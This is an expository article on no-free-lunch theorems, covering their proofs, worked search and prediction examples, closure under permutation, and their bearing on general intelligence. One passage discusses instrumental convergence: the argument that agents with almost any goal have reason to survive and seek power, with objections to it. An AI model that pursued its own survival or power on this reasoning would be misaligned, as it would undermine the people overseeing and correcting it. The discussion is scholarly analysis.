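# What no-free-lunch theorems imply for general intelligence and convergent goals

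## What no-free-lunch theorems are about and what they are used to argue

In machine learning and the mathematics of search, a no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that all methods of a given kind perform equally well on average over a sufficiently symmetric set of problems. A method that does better than chance on some of these problems must do worse than chance on others, and the gains and losses cancel. David Wolpert published a first version for learning from data in 1992, as did Schaffer in 1994, and Wolpert and Macready proved counterparts for search in 1997.

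Opinions differ widely on how important the theorems are. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, cite computer scientists who rank them "among the most important theorems in statistical learning" and a philosopher who reads them as a radical form of scepticism. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from AI), quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who dismisses the search version as trivial. The proofs are short, and most of the disagreement is about what follows from them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, for instance, accept the mathematics but reject Wolpert's conclusion that "all learning algorithms are equivalent".

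### Searching, predicting and acting

A baker looking for the best oven temperature for a new loaf has a search problem. She bakes at one temperature, judges the loaf, and uses the results so far to pick the next temperature. A search method is a rule for making that choice, and a good one finds a good loaf in few trials. Her usual rule is to move in small steps towards whatever turned out better, which works because similar temperatures produce similar bread. If a separate die roll set the quality of the loaf at each temperature instead, a result at 200 degrees would carry no information about 210, and no order of trials would be better on average than any other. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online explainer, bases its whole account on a function made by such die rolls.

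Prediction means using seen cases to guess about unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict, from the earlier bowls alone, whether today's will be tasty. In another version, the bowls differ in temperature, colour and smell, each of which can take two values. That makes eight kinds of bowl, and someone who has tasted six of them has to guess about the other two. In this setting, a learning algorithm is any rule, sensible or not, that turns a record of past bowls into a guess.

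The baker and the oatmeal eater face a world that stays the same whatever they do. But when a commuter in an unfamiliar town picks a route each morning, sees some traffic and arrives early or late, her choice affects both what she learns and where she is when she next has to choose. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, sets out the usual formal model of such cases. At each step the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Formally, an *environment* amounts to a table of probabilities for the next observation and, in models that include rewards, the next reward, given everything that has happened so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. "Take the ring road unless it was jammed yesterday" is part of a policy.

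The reward in this picture represents the agent's *final goal*, which is what it values for its own sake. Theorists represent final goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, or by a reward function, which assigns one to each state of the world. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent pursues because it helps with something else. The commuter wants to arrive on time in order to keep her job, and presumably wants the job for the sake of other things. Final goals can in principle be very strange. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the examples of an artificial agent that cares only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that cares only about calculating decimal places of pi. Instrumental goals may vary less. Bostrom uses the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone values for itself.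 People with very different aims do it because trouble with the authorities would interfere with most of those aims.

### Inductive bias and priors

The sun has risen every day so far, but it does not follow logically that it will rise tomorrow. Anyone who expects it to is relying on more than the record of past sunrises. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses this example to introduce *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some predictions over others that fit its data equally well. The term is not a criticism, since a learner without inductive bias would have no reason to predict anything in particular.

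Their numerical puzzle makes the point more sharply. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in the same range. Three cases are available: 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11. Where does 0 go? Nearly everyone answers 0, on the hypothesis that the rule leaves each number alone, or f(x) = x. But the rule

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 as a clock's does at 12, fits the three cases just as well, because the added term vanishes at 4, 8 and 11. It sends 0 to 9. There are 19¹⁶ rules that fit the data, about 288 quintillion, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. The preference for f(x) = x may be an excellent one, but it did not come from the three cases.

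An inductive bias can be made explicit as a *prior*, the probabilities that a learner assigns to possible problems, worlds or goals before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then determines everything the learner concludes from its data. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI discusses two priors for a coin of unknown make. They lead to very different conclusions, although each can be taken as a statement of ignorance.

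Suppose first that the coin has some fixed tendency to land heads, and that every tendency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is then

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Four heads in a row raise the learner's estimate of the chance of heads to 5/6. A learner with this prior learns a coin's bias fairly quickly. Suppose instead that every *sequence* of heads and tails is equally likely. A thousand heads followed by another head is then exactly as probable as a thousand heads followed by a tail, so the learner still puts the chance of heads at one half after a thousand heads, and no number of further tosses will change that. The thousand tosses are consistent with both priors.

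Inductive biases can take forms other than a prior, such as the baker's habit of taking small steps or a scientist's sense of which hypotheses are worth testing. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the scientist's bias as supplied gradually, as guesses to try one after another, whereas a Bayesian has to specify all of it at the start.

### Hume's problem, by counting

The worry behind no-free-lunch theorems is much older than machine learning. In 1739 David Hume asked what reasoning takes people from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when they expect a loaf of bread to nourish them because similar loaves always have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume held that such reasoning would need a principle of uniformity, on which unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and he looked for an argument for that principle. A demonstrative argument,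 like those of geometry, would have to show that denying the principle is a contradiction, but anyone can conceive of the course of nature changing tomorrow. A probable argument, from experience, would be circular, because past uniformity supports future uniformity only for someone who already accepts the principle. Hume accepted that people draw such inferences and attributed them to custom, or habit.

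No-free-lunch theorems are a counting version of this problem for finite cases. In the oatmeal example, three mornings have eight possible histories, from three tasty bowls to three bad ones. A prediction rule gives a guess for each of seven possible records: the empty record on the first morning, two possible records on the second and four on the third. That makes 2⁷ = 128 rules. One predicts more of the same, another predicts a change, and another guesses "tasty" whatever the record. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that each of the 128 rules makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This is because, whatever a rule guesses on a given morning, one of the two possible bowls makes the guess right and the other makes it wrong, so each pattern of hits and misses belongs to exactly one history. If the eight histories have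 equal weight, every rule is wrong half the time on average.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare such results with the demonstrative half of Hume's dilemma. For any rule that works from data alone, there are possible situations in which it does badly, and we can suppose without contradiction that one of them is actual. The statement about averages also requires giving every history equal weight, which is itself a prior. It is the coin-tosser's second prior, under which seeing a thousand heads does not change the prediction for the next toss.

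Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, disputes the link to Hume and argues that the theorems correspond instead to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman observed that past data always fit several patterns that continue in different ways, so even if we are justified in projecting past patterns into the future, we still have to choose which one to project. The puzzle about where 0 goes has this form.

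### Three arguments from the theorems

The best-known use of the theorems is to argue against general intelligence. François Chollet, the creator of the Keras machine-learning library, wrote in the essay to which MIRI replied that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that the theorem proves this. On this argument, a general intelligence would have to do better than chance across all possible problems. No algorithm can do that, so every intelligence must specialize in some class of problems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) recently used a version of this argument against definitions of artificial general intelligence in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They add that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, none left for any of them. They conclude that a definition covering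 every computable task describes something unattainable. Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, has also disputed the point in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that people also often cite the theorems for a more modest conclusion, that each problem requires its own specially tailored inductive bias. They go on to oppose this view. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an objection to formalising intelligence at all. If intelligence means above-average performance on unknown problems, the theorems seem to show that no algorithm has it.

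The next argument is about measuring intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a general measure for arbitrary machines that does not take humans as the standard. It sums an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to those that a short program can generate. Hibbard showed that in a finite setting where the environment never returns to an earlier state, weighting all environments of a given size equally gives every agent the same score, the average of the possible rewards. Unequal weights do distinguish between agents, but they can be made to favour any environment. Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, and for any chosen environment Hibbard constructs a computer that gives that environment a weight of one half and all the others together almost none. Hibbard concludes that the measure needs a constraint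 on the choice of computer. The more sweeping argument concludes that no measure can be neutral, because one that treats all environments alike cannot distinguish between agents, and any that does distinguish between them favours some environments over others.

The remaining argument concerns *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means. Survival is the standard example. An agent with almost any aim for the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it attaches no value to its own existence. Bostrom infers that one may be able to predict some of a highly intelligent agent's behavior while knowing "virtually nothing" about its final goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims that Bostrom's formulation joins. The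 first is that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of convergence by their strength. Several researchers have also tried to prove versions of the claim mathematically, in what are known as power-seeking theorems.

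The objection is to phrases such as "a wide range of goals" and "most goals". For any goal that survival serves, one can write down another that survival defeats, by moving the highest value to the outcome in which the agent is switched off. Calling one sort of goal typical and the other unusual requires a prior over goals, and if nobody knows anything about the agent, there is no evidence for choosing one. Weighting every conceivable goal equally is also a prior, and it is no better justified than any other. According to this argument, predictions about the instrumental goals of an unknown agent therefore depend on a distribution over final goals that nobody can justify.

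## The theorems stated and proved

### The search theorem

The search theorem concerns functions whose values are unknown until they are looked up. Let X be a finite set of n inputs, such as oven temperatures, and Y a finite set of r possible values, such as marks for a loaf. A search problem is a function f from X to Y, and there are rⁿ such functions. To *query* an input is to find the value of f there. A search method A picks a first input to query, then at each step uses the inputs and values it already has to pick a new input to query. After m queries it has a list of m values, V(f, m, A). A performance measure Φ turns this list into a score, such as the highest value in the list.

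Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that for any two methods A and B, any number of queries m, any measure Φ and any score k,

Σ δ(k, Φ(V(f, m, A))) = Σ δ(k, Φ(V(f, m, B))).

This is nearly the notation of Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*. Both sums run over all rⁿ functions, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the functions on which a method gets the score k. The equation means that any two methods get any given score on equally many functions, so their average scores are equal, as are their medians and their chances of doing very badly. Someone who wants a high value does no better on average by stepping towards higher neighbours than by stepping towards lower ones.

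The equality depends on several conditions besides the equal weight on every function. X and Y have to be finite, as they are for anything a digital computer can represent. Only distinct queries count, so repeating an input neither helps nor hurts a method. The score depends only on the list of values, not on running time. Every query goes on the list, so a hill-climber that checks five neighbours before moving to the best one has made five queries. Finally, a method can get information about f only through queries, so Wolpert and Macready exclude techniques such as branch and bound, which exploit known facts about the cost of partial solutions.

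The proof consists of counting the functions f on which A produces a particular list of values v₁, …, vₘ. A picks its first input x₁ before it has any values, so x₁ is the same for every function, and f(x₁) must equal v₁. The pair (x₁, v₁) then determines the next input x₂, and f(x₂) must equal v₂. By the same reasoning at each later step, the list fixes f at m different inputs and leaves the other n − m free. Each free input can have any of r values, so A produces the list on exactly rⁿ⁻ᵐ functions, and this number is the same for every method. Since Φ depends only on the list, summing over all lists with the score k gives the theorem. If a method tosses coins, the argument holds for each possible sequence of tosses, and therefore for their average.

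We can also state this argument in terms of probability. Drawing f uniformly from all rⁿ functions is equivalent to rolling a fair r-sided die once for each input. Whatever values a method has already found, the value at any input it has not queried is still equally likely to be any member of Y, so the next value has the same distribution however the method chooses a new input. Wolpert and Macready's proof uses this step in an induction on m. English's *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* (1996) compares the inputs to identical roulette wheels.

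In a preface he added later, English makes the stronger claim that the choice of queries is statistically independent of the values they return. This cannot be right for an adaptive method, whose second query depends on the first value by design. Under the uniform distribution, the *next* value is independent of everything used to choose the query that returns it, which is enough to prove the theorem.

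Search algorithms can all perform equally and still perform well. English calculates that if the values are independent and spread evenly over a range, about 460 queries in any order give a 99 percent chance of finding a value in the top 1 percent of the range.

Wolpert and Macready also proved a version for functions that change between queries. It averages over all the ways the function might change and leaves out the first value, which comes before any change. Methods can differ for one kind of change. For example, if the whole function shifts one place along a line at each step, a method that moves with it gets the same value every time, and other methods do not.

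### Eight functions worked through

There are 2³ = 8 functions from the three inputs a, b and c to the values 0 and 1. Suppose the aim is to find a 1 within two queries. One method always queries a and then b. An adaptive method queries a first, then c if the value at a is 0 or b if it is 1.

| Values at a, b, c | Fixed order finds | Adaptive order finds | Never falls from a to c |
|---|---|---|---|
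| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | no |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | yes |

Each method finds a 1 in six of the eight cases. The fixed order fails on 000 and 001, and the adaptive order fails on 000 and 010, so the adaptive order's gain on 001 is offset by its loss on 010. Each of the four possible lists (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) also appears exactly twice under each method, matching the formula rⁿ⁻ᵐ = 2³⁻² = 2. Any score based on these lists therefore has the same average under both methods.

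The ban on repeated queries matters because a method that queries a twice finds a 1 in only four of the eight cases.

Suppose we keep only the four functions whose values never decrease from a to c, which are 000, 001, 011 and 111. A single query at c finds a 1 in three of the four, while a single query at a finds one only in 111. With two queries, the fixed order now succeeds in two cases and the adaptive order in three. The adaptive order is the same as before, but the set no longer includes the functions on which it did worse than the fixed order.

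### Closure under permutation

The set of eight functions has a symmetry that the set of four lacks. A set of functions is *closed under permutation* if shuffling any member's values among the inputs always gives a function in the set. Shuffling 001 can produce 100, which drops from 1 at a to 0 at b and so is not among the four. Closing the set of four requires adding 010, 100, 101 and 110, which brings back all eight.

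Functions that are shuffled versions of one another form a class, so each value appears the same number of times in every member of a class. The eight functions fall into four classes: 000 alone, the three functions with a single 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 alone. A closed set is a union of whole classes, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions in the example are closed. This share falls very fast as the number of inputs grows.

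Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed in 2001 that, when all functions in a set have equal weight, all methods perform equally on the set, for every number of queries and every measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This is the *sharpened* no-free-lunch theorem.

Igel and Toussaint extended the theorem to functions with unequal weights. Let p(f) be the probability that f is the function to search. All methods perform equally if and only if p(f) = p(g) whenever f and g belong to the same class. Weights may differ between classes. For example, no search method would have an advantage if 000 had a probability of 0.4, each function with a single 1 had 0.1, each function with two 1s had 0.05, and 111 had 0.15. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) gives a slightly stricter condition, that the guarantee holds only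 under uniform sampling from a closed set.

To see that the condition is sufficient, let a method run on a function until it has queried every input. Anyone who knows the method can reconstruct the function from the resulting list of values, because the method fixes the first input, the first value determines the second input, and so on. Different functions therefore give different lists. Within one class, every list is an ordering of the same values, and there are as many orderings as functions. So across the functions in the class, each method produces each ordering exactly once. If those functions are equally probable, the orderings are too, whatever the method.

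Conversely, suppose that g is a shuffled version of f and that p(f) and p(g) differ. Let A query all the inputs in some fixed order. Let B query them in the correspondingly shuffled order, so that B's list on g is the same as A's list on f. If the measure gives 1 point for this list and 0 for any other, A's expected score is p(f) and B's is p(g), so the methods do not perform equally.

The measure in that second half is contrived, so the theorem guarantees little where closure fails. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, point out that if a set is not closed, it follows only that some pair of methods differs on some measure. The difference may be tiny, or concern a score nobody cares about. They also explain why allowing repeated queries breaks the symmetry. A search that can return to an input is equivalent to a non-repeating search over a larger set of inputs, some of which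 are copies that must have the same value. Shuffling the values can give copies different values, so the set of functions on the larger input set is not closed.

Closure allows the values at different inputs to be related. In English's needle-in-a-haystack example, exactly one input has the value 1, the rest have the value 0, and the needle is equally likely to be at any input. Finding a 0 makes each remaining input more likely to be the needle, but by the same amount, so the searcher has no reason to prefer one over another. Probability theorists call such values *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when they are swapped. Igel and Toussaint show that every method needs an average of (n + 1)/(s + 1) queries to find one of s wanted inputs among n. For one needle among three inputs, that is two queries.

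Wolpert and Macready describe success in search as a kind of alignment between a method and the prior over functions. One row of numbers gives the probability that the method produces a given list on each function, and another gives the prior probability of each function. The overall chance of the list is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is large when both rows have large entries in the same places. All methods are equally aligned with the uniform prior.

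Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019), in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, present a conservation result that they regard as free of the closure condition. For any method and any distribution of clues, the method's advantage over random sampling sums to zero across all target sets of a given size, because each point belongs to equally many of those sets. But the collection of all target sets of a given size is itself closed under permutation, and this symmetry is why the clues don't have to be symmetric.

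### Error outside the training set

In the prediction versions, a learner gets a *training set* of labeled inputs and has to guess the labels of the remaining inputs. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner's gains and losses relative to chance also cancel in this setting. In the simplest case, a fixed rule assigns one of two labels to each input. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner then mislabels half of the inputs outside its training set.

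To prove this, we take any input x outside the training set and pair each rule with the rule that differs from it only at x. The two rules agree on the training set, so the learner gets the same data from both and makes the same guess about x. That guess is right for one rule and wrong for the other. Every rule belongs to exactly one such pair, so the average error at x is one half.

In the oatmeal example, with six of the eight kinds of bowl tasted, four labellings of the other two are possible. Any guess has no errors under one labelling, one error under two, and two errors under the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that the result also holds if the labels are noisy, so that a given kind of bowl is tasty only with some probability. The expected error on unseen inputs, averaged uniformly over those probabilities, is again one half. The inputs may occur with any frequencies.

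Prediction requires a stronger symmetry than search does. In the needle-in-a-haystack set 001, 010 and 100, all search methods are equal. But a learner that has seen one value and guesses 0 for the other two inputs is right two thirds of the time on average, compared with one third for a learner that guesses 1. The same holds for the earlier coin with an unknown but fixed tendency to land heads. All orderings of a given number of heads and tails are equally probable, so no order of inspecting the tosses finds heads faster, but past tosses still help predict the next one. Shuffling values among inputs doesn't change how often each value occurs, and a learner can exploit that frequency. The prediction theorem therefore also requires the labels to be interchangeable at each unseen input.

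Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, stated the result for pairs of learners. For any two learning algorithms A and B, there are, loosely speaking, as many targets on which A has the lower expected error outside the training set as targets on which B does. One of his examples is cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back part of the data, testing several learning algorithms on it and keeping the best. Averaged over all targets, it does only as well on unseen inputs as anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst.

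The equality depends on how one counts errors. It holds for zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. But Wolpert (1995) noted in a working paper that it fails for others, such as quadratic loss, which is the square of the distance between guess and truth. If the labels are 0 and 1, a guess of ½ always has a quadratic loss of ¼, while a guess of 0 or 1 has a loss of ½ on average over all targets. A learner can guess ½ without using its data, so the lower loss does not come from learning.

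Rao and colleagues (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accept Schaffer's law as true but argue that counting every target equally, however probable it is, makes sense only in "a uniformly random universe". Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, answers that the theorems do not assume such a universe, and points to a version that averages over all *priors* instead of all targets. In that version, if algorithm A beats algorithm B under some priors, B's advantage under the rest offsets A's.

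Mathematically, this adds little. A uniform average over all priors gives every target the same average weight, so the expected errors are the same as under the uniform prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the demand for justification up one level, since weighting all priors equally also needs a justification. But Wolpert is right on the narrower point that knowing only that the true prior is not uniform does not help anyone choose a method. In the three-input search, querying c is better if the set contains only functions that never fall, and querying a is better if it contains only functions that never rise. Someone who knows only that the set is lopsided cannot tell which to query.

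### A hard problem for every learner

Textbooks on statistical learning theory often use the name "no free lunch" for a different theorem, which involves no average over problems. Its usual form comes from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, gives a computer-checked proof. Let X be a set of inputs, each with one of two labels, and let a learner receive m random examples, where m is less than half the size of X. Then for every learner there is a distribution of labelled inputs such that

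- some rule predicts the labels without any error, and
- with probability at least 1/7, the learner's error is greater than 1/8.

Error here means the probability of a wrong guess on a fresh draw from the same distribution, which may be an input the learner has already seen. Learning theory normally uses this measure, while Wolpert's measure excludes inputs in the training set.

Sutherland (2024), in the lecture notes *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, derives the constants by taking 2m equally likely inputs and labelling each by a coin toss. The learner's m examples cover at most half of the inputs, so a randomly drawn test input is unseen with probability at least ½. On an unseen input the learner is wrong half the time, because its data carry no information about that coin toss. Its error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼. Since an average cannot exceed all the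 numbers that go into it, at least one labelling gives an expected error of ¼ or more, and the proof fixes that labelling.

It remains to turn an expected error into a probability. Let q be the probability that the error is greater than 1/8. When it is greater, it is at most 1, and otherwise it is at most 1/8. So

¼ ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/8,

which gives q ≥ 1/7.

For each learner and each m, there is a hard distribution, which may be different for a different learner or m. As Sutherland notes, it does not follow that there is a single distribution on which a given learner keeps failing however much data it gets.

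A version of the theorem covers problems where the correct rule is known to belong to a limited class. The limit on learning then depends on the class's *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. When m is at most d/2, the constants 1/8 and 1/7 still apply. For larger m, Sutherland proves that every learner has some distribution on which its error exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with probability greater than 1/100. For d = 11 and 1,000 examples, this bound is about 0.03 percent. A learner that can assume a small class therefore faces a much weaker limit, and standard methods come close to the best possible rate.

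### Equal on average, or beatable somewhere

The name "no free lunch" is used both for the claim that all learners are equal on average and for the claim that every learner fails on some problem that another learner can solve. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the proof of the second, worst-case claim also uses a uniform average. It uses the average only to find one bad labelling, and the weights don't matter after that. Rejecting the uniform prior is therefore a reason to dismiss the first claim but not the second.

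A small search problem shows that one choice can be the best bet even though no choice always succeeds. Let 001, 011 and 100 be three functions, each listing its values at points a, b and c, and allow one query to find a 1. A query at c succeeds on 001 and 011 but fails on 100. A query at a succeeds only on 100, and a query at b only on 011. Every choice therefore fails on some function that another choice solves. But if the three functions are equally likely, c is the best bet, with a 2/3 chance of success compared with 1/3 for a or b.

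Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a more dramatic case from Gordon Belot's work on predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. Belot showed that, for several notions of success, every computable prediction rule has a rival that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too. No rule is best, so none is universal. But the rules are far from equivalent, since each is strictly worse than some other rule.

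Search methods that perform equally well on average can still perform differently on individual problems. Wolpert and Macready construct two search methods on three inputs, with a measure that gives 0, 1 or 2 points. The second method beats the first by two points on one function, and the first never beats the second by that much but makes up the difference through smaller wins on other functions. Someone who mainly wants to avoid doing much worse than the alternative would have a reason to choose the second method, even with every function weighted equally.

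## When the theorems' assumptions hold for a real agent

The theorems limit a real agent only where its situation meets their conditions. The search theorem requires every shuffled version of a problem to be as likely as the original, and the agent must learn about the problem only through queries. Computation must not count against the agent, repeating a query must bring no benefit, and the score must depend only on the values the agent has found, which excludes many contests with an opponent. The prediction theorem requires both labels to be equally likely at each unseen input, whatever the agent has observed. A few real situations meet all of a theorem's conditions, but most everyday ones do not.

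### How rare symmetric sets are

Igel and Toussaint calculated how many sets of functions are closed under permutation. For example, there are 2⁸ = 256 functions from eight inputs to the values 0 and 1. Two of these functions are shuffled versions of each other exactly when they have the same number of 1s, which can be anything from zero to eight, so there are nine classes. A closed set is a union of whole classes, which gives 2⁹ − 1 = 511 non-empty closed sets, out of 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or about 10⁷⁷, non-empty sets altogether. A non-empty set picked at random therefore has about a 4 in 10⁷⁵ chance of being closed.

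Igel and Toussaint infer that the sets of problems people face in practice are unlikely to be closed. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, rejects this inference, following an earlier objection by Whitley and Watson. Under a random draw, any particular set is almost impossible, including the one people actually face. But real sets of problems are not drawn at random, and supposing that they are assumes for sets the same uniformity that critics of the theorems reject for functions. The count of closed sets still shows how restrictive closure is. It is reasonable to expect closure only where the process that produces the problems treats all inputs alike.

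Igel and Toussaint's better argument starts from the fact that in most practical problems, some inputs are neighbours and others are not. For the baker, 200 and 201 degrees are neighbours, while 200 and 260 are not. Suppose that the best and worst loaves never come from neighbouring temperatures. Shuffling the values can always put the best loaf next to the worst, so the set of functions with this property is not closed under shuffling. The argument relies only on this modest fact about neighbouring temperatures, and not on any assumption about how the set was picked.

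The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, fails closure too. McDermott gives an example with six cities. Visiting them in order is the shortest tour, with length 6, and swapping two consecutive cities gives six other tours of length 8. The longest tour has length 32. Exchanging the lengths of the shortest and longest tours, while keeping the rest the same, gives lengths that no set of distances can produce. The tour that visits the cities in order would then have length 32, and each of its legs also appears in four of the six tours of length 8. Those six tours would therefore need a total length of at least 4 × 32 = 128, but their lengths add up to 48.

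McDermott also corrects Scott Aaronson, who summarized the theorem as the claim that no method beats brute force on random instances of an optimization problem. A random travelling-salesman instance still has structure, because the length of a tour is a sum of distances, so it is very different from a random function on tours. *Conditions that Obviate the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* examines three common classes of combinatorial problems and concludes that only trivial subclasses satisfy the theorems' conditions.

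Escaping the theorem in this way does not show which method to use. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) proves that closure fails for functions that are sums of terms with two variables each, but calls the consequence "rather weak". Marshall and Hinton similarly warn that the resulting differences may be tiny. A more specific property, such as the *locality* McDermott describes, is more useful. Locality holds when neighbouring inputs differ less in value, on average, than inputs picked at random. It is a reason to look near the best results so far, as the baker does.

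Even with locality, whether climbing works better than descending depends on what counts as success. Suppose someone takes a function that is easy to climb and swaps the values of its best and worst points. A method that climbs will still find many good points, but it will miss the best one, which now lies among the bad points, where a method that descends will find it. If the original and altered functions are equally likely, and only finding the best point counts, climbing and descending succeed equally often.

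### Random keys and fair coins

The search theorem applies to someone who has to guess a truly random key and learns only whether each guess is right. Every key is equally likely to be correct, and a wrong guess rules out only that key, so greater intelligence would not improve the choice of the next guess. By Igel and Toussaint's formula for average search time, finding a random four-digit PIN takes 5,000.5 guesses on average, in any order without repeats. A random 128-bit key takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses, or more than five trillion years at a billion billion guesses a second.

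McDermott writes that he has seen no set of real-world problems that is closed under permutation. Random keys seem to be an exception, though people create them deliberately to have this symmetry. The symmetry is easily lost when people choose their own PINs, because they favour birthdays and simple patterns, which makes some guesses better than others. An attacker who has encrypted messages and knows how the cipher works is also not limited to yes-or-no answers about guessed keys, so the theorem does not rule out attacks that exploit a weakness in the cipher.

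Independent, fair coin flips are the corresponding case for prediction. Every sequence is equally likely, so every prediction rule is right half the time on average. The uniform distribution here describes a physical process, unlike a uniform prior that someone adopts out of ignorance.

Wolpert points out that statistical physics assigns equal probability to detailed patterns, such as the possible arrangements of many tiny magnets that each point up or down, and that thousands of experiments support this. An agent in such a world could still make good predictions about totals. With 10,000 magnets that do not interact, seeing some of them does not help predict another, but the share pointing up will be between 49 and 51 percent about 95 percent of the time.

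### Knowledge that does not come from queries

A driver knows a 100-kilometre route to a town and wonders whether another road would be shorter. After 40 kilometres on that road, she would still be 70 kilometres from the town in a straight line. The rest of the trip can't be shorter than that, so every route that starts this way is at least 110 kilometres long, and she can reject them all without measuring any. Route-finding programs use distance estimates in the same way. The estimates would be useless if someone shuffled the lengths among the routes.

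McDermott's example from automatic programming shows how much someone who knows the scoring rule can learn from a single query. A candidate program takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gets a point for each of the four input combinations on which its output is correct. Suppose the program "both inputs are 1" scores 4. It must then match the target on every input, so anyone who knows the rule can work out that "at least one input is 1" scores 2 and "the first input is 0" scores 1. A searcher who sees only scores would have to try those programs to find out.

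Knowledge of a problem helps only if the search method uses it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, observes that people often apply the same general method to every travelling-salesman instance, even when they have the full list of distances. They then act as if they knew only that it was a travelling-salesman problem.

### Repeated choices and the cost of thinking

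The search theorem leaves out repeated queries because finding the same value twice does not help someone who only wants to find a good one. The commuter, however, benefits from a good route every time she takes it. Suppose each route is permanently good or bad, with a fair coin toss deciding which. If she tries a new route on each of two days, she can expect one good journey. If she keeps the first route when it is good and switches when it is bad, her chance of a good second journey rises from ½ to ¾, so she can expect 1.25 good journeys. The second policy is better even though every assignment of good and bad to the routes is equally likely.

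Statisticians call these bandit problems, after slot machines with different unknown payouts. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), note that the theorems need not apply to such problems because the agent can return to an earlier choice. The commuter's advantage depends on routes staying the same. If a new coin toss settled the quality of every route each morning, her record would be useless. The search theorem already assumes a fixed function, which is enough to make learning worthwhile for an agent that can repeat its choices.

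Wolpert and Macready also say that their measure ignores running time and memory. A real agent uses both, and methods that need the same number of queries can use very different amounts of them. Someone guessing a random key should try the keys in whichever order takes the least computation, such as list order, because no order finds the key sooner on average. When each query is a month-long experiment in a field with known regularities, a week of calculation is worthwhile if it saves one experiment.

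### Training against an opponent

Wolpert and Macready define self-play as a process in which players compete in training games to produce a champion, which then faces an opponent the designer doesn't control. They judge the champion by its payoff against the most damaging reply. Their smallest example allows two training games and has two strategies, two possible replies to each, and a high or low payoff for each combination, which makes 16 possible payoff tables.

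Suppose an agent trains to choose between two strategies, its opponent has two possible replies, and each payoff is either high or low. There are 16 possible payoff tables, and seven of them contain a strategy that guarantees a high payoff. One training method plays strategy 1 against both replies, keeps it if both payoffs are high, and otherwise switches to strategy 2. This method ends with a strategy that guarantees a high payoff in all seven tables. Another method plays each strategy once, against the same reply, and keeps one that got a high payoff. It ends with such a strategy in only six tables. A strategy picked without training guarantees a high payoff in four. Because all 16 tables have equal weight, the first method's advantage is a free lunch under the uniform prior.

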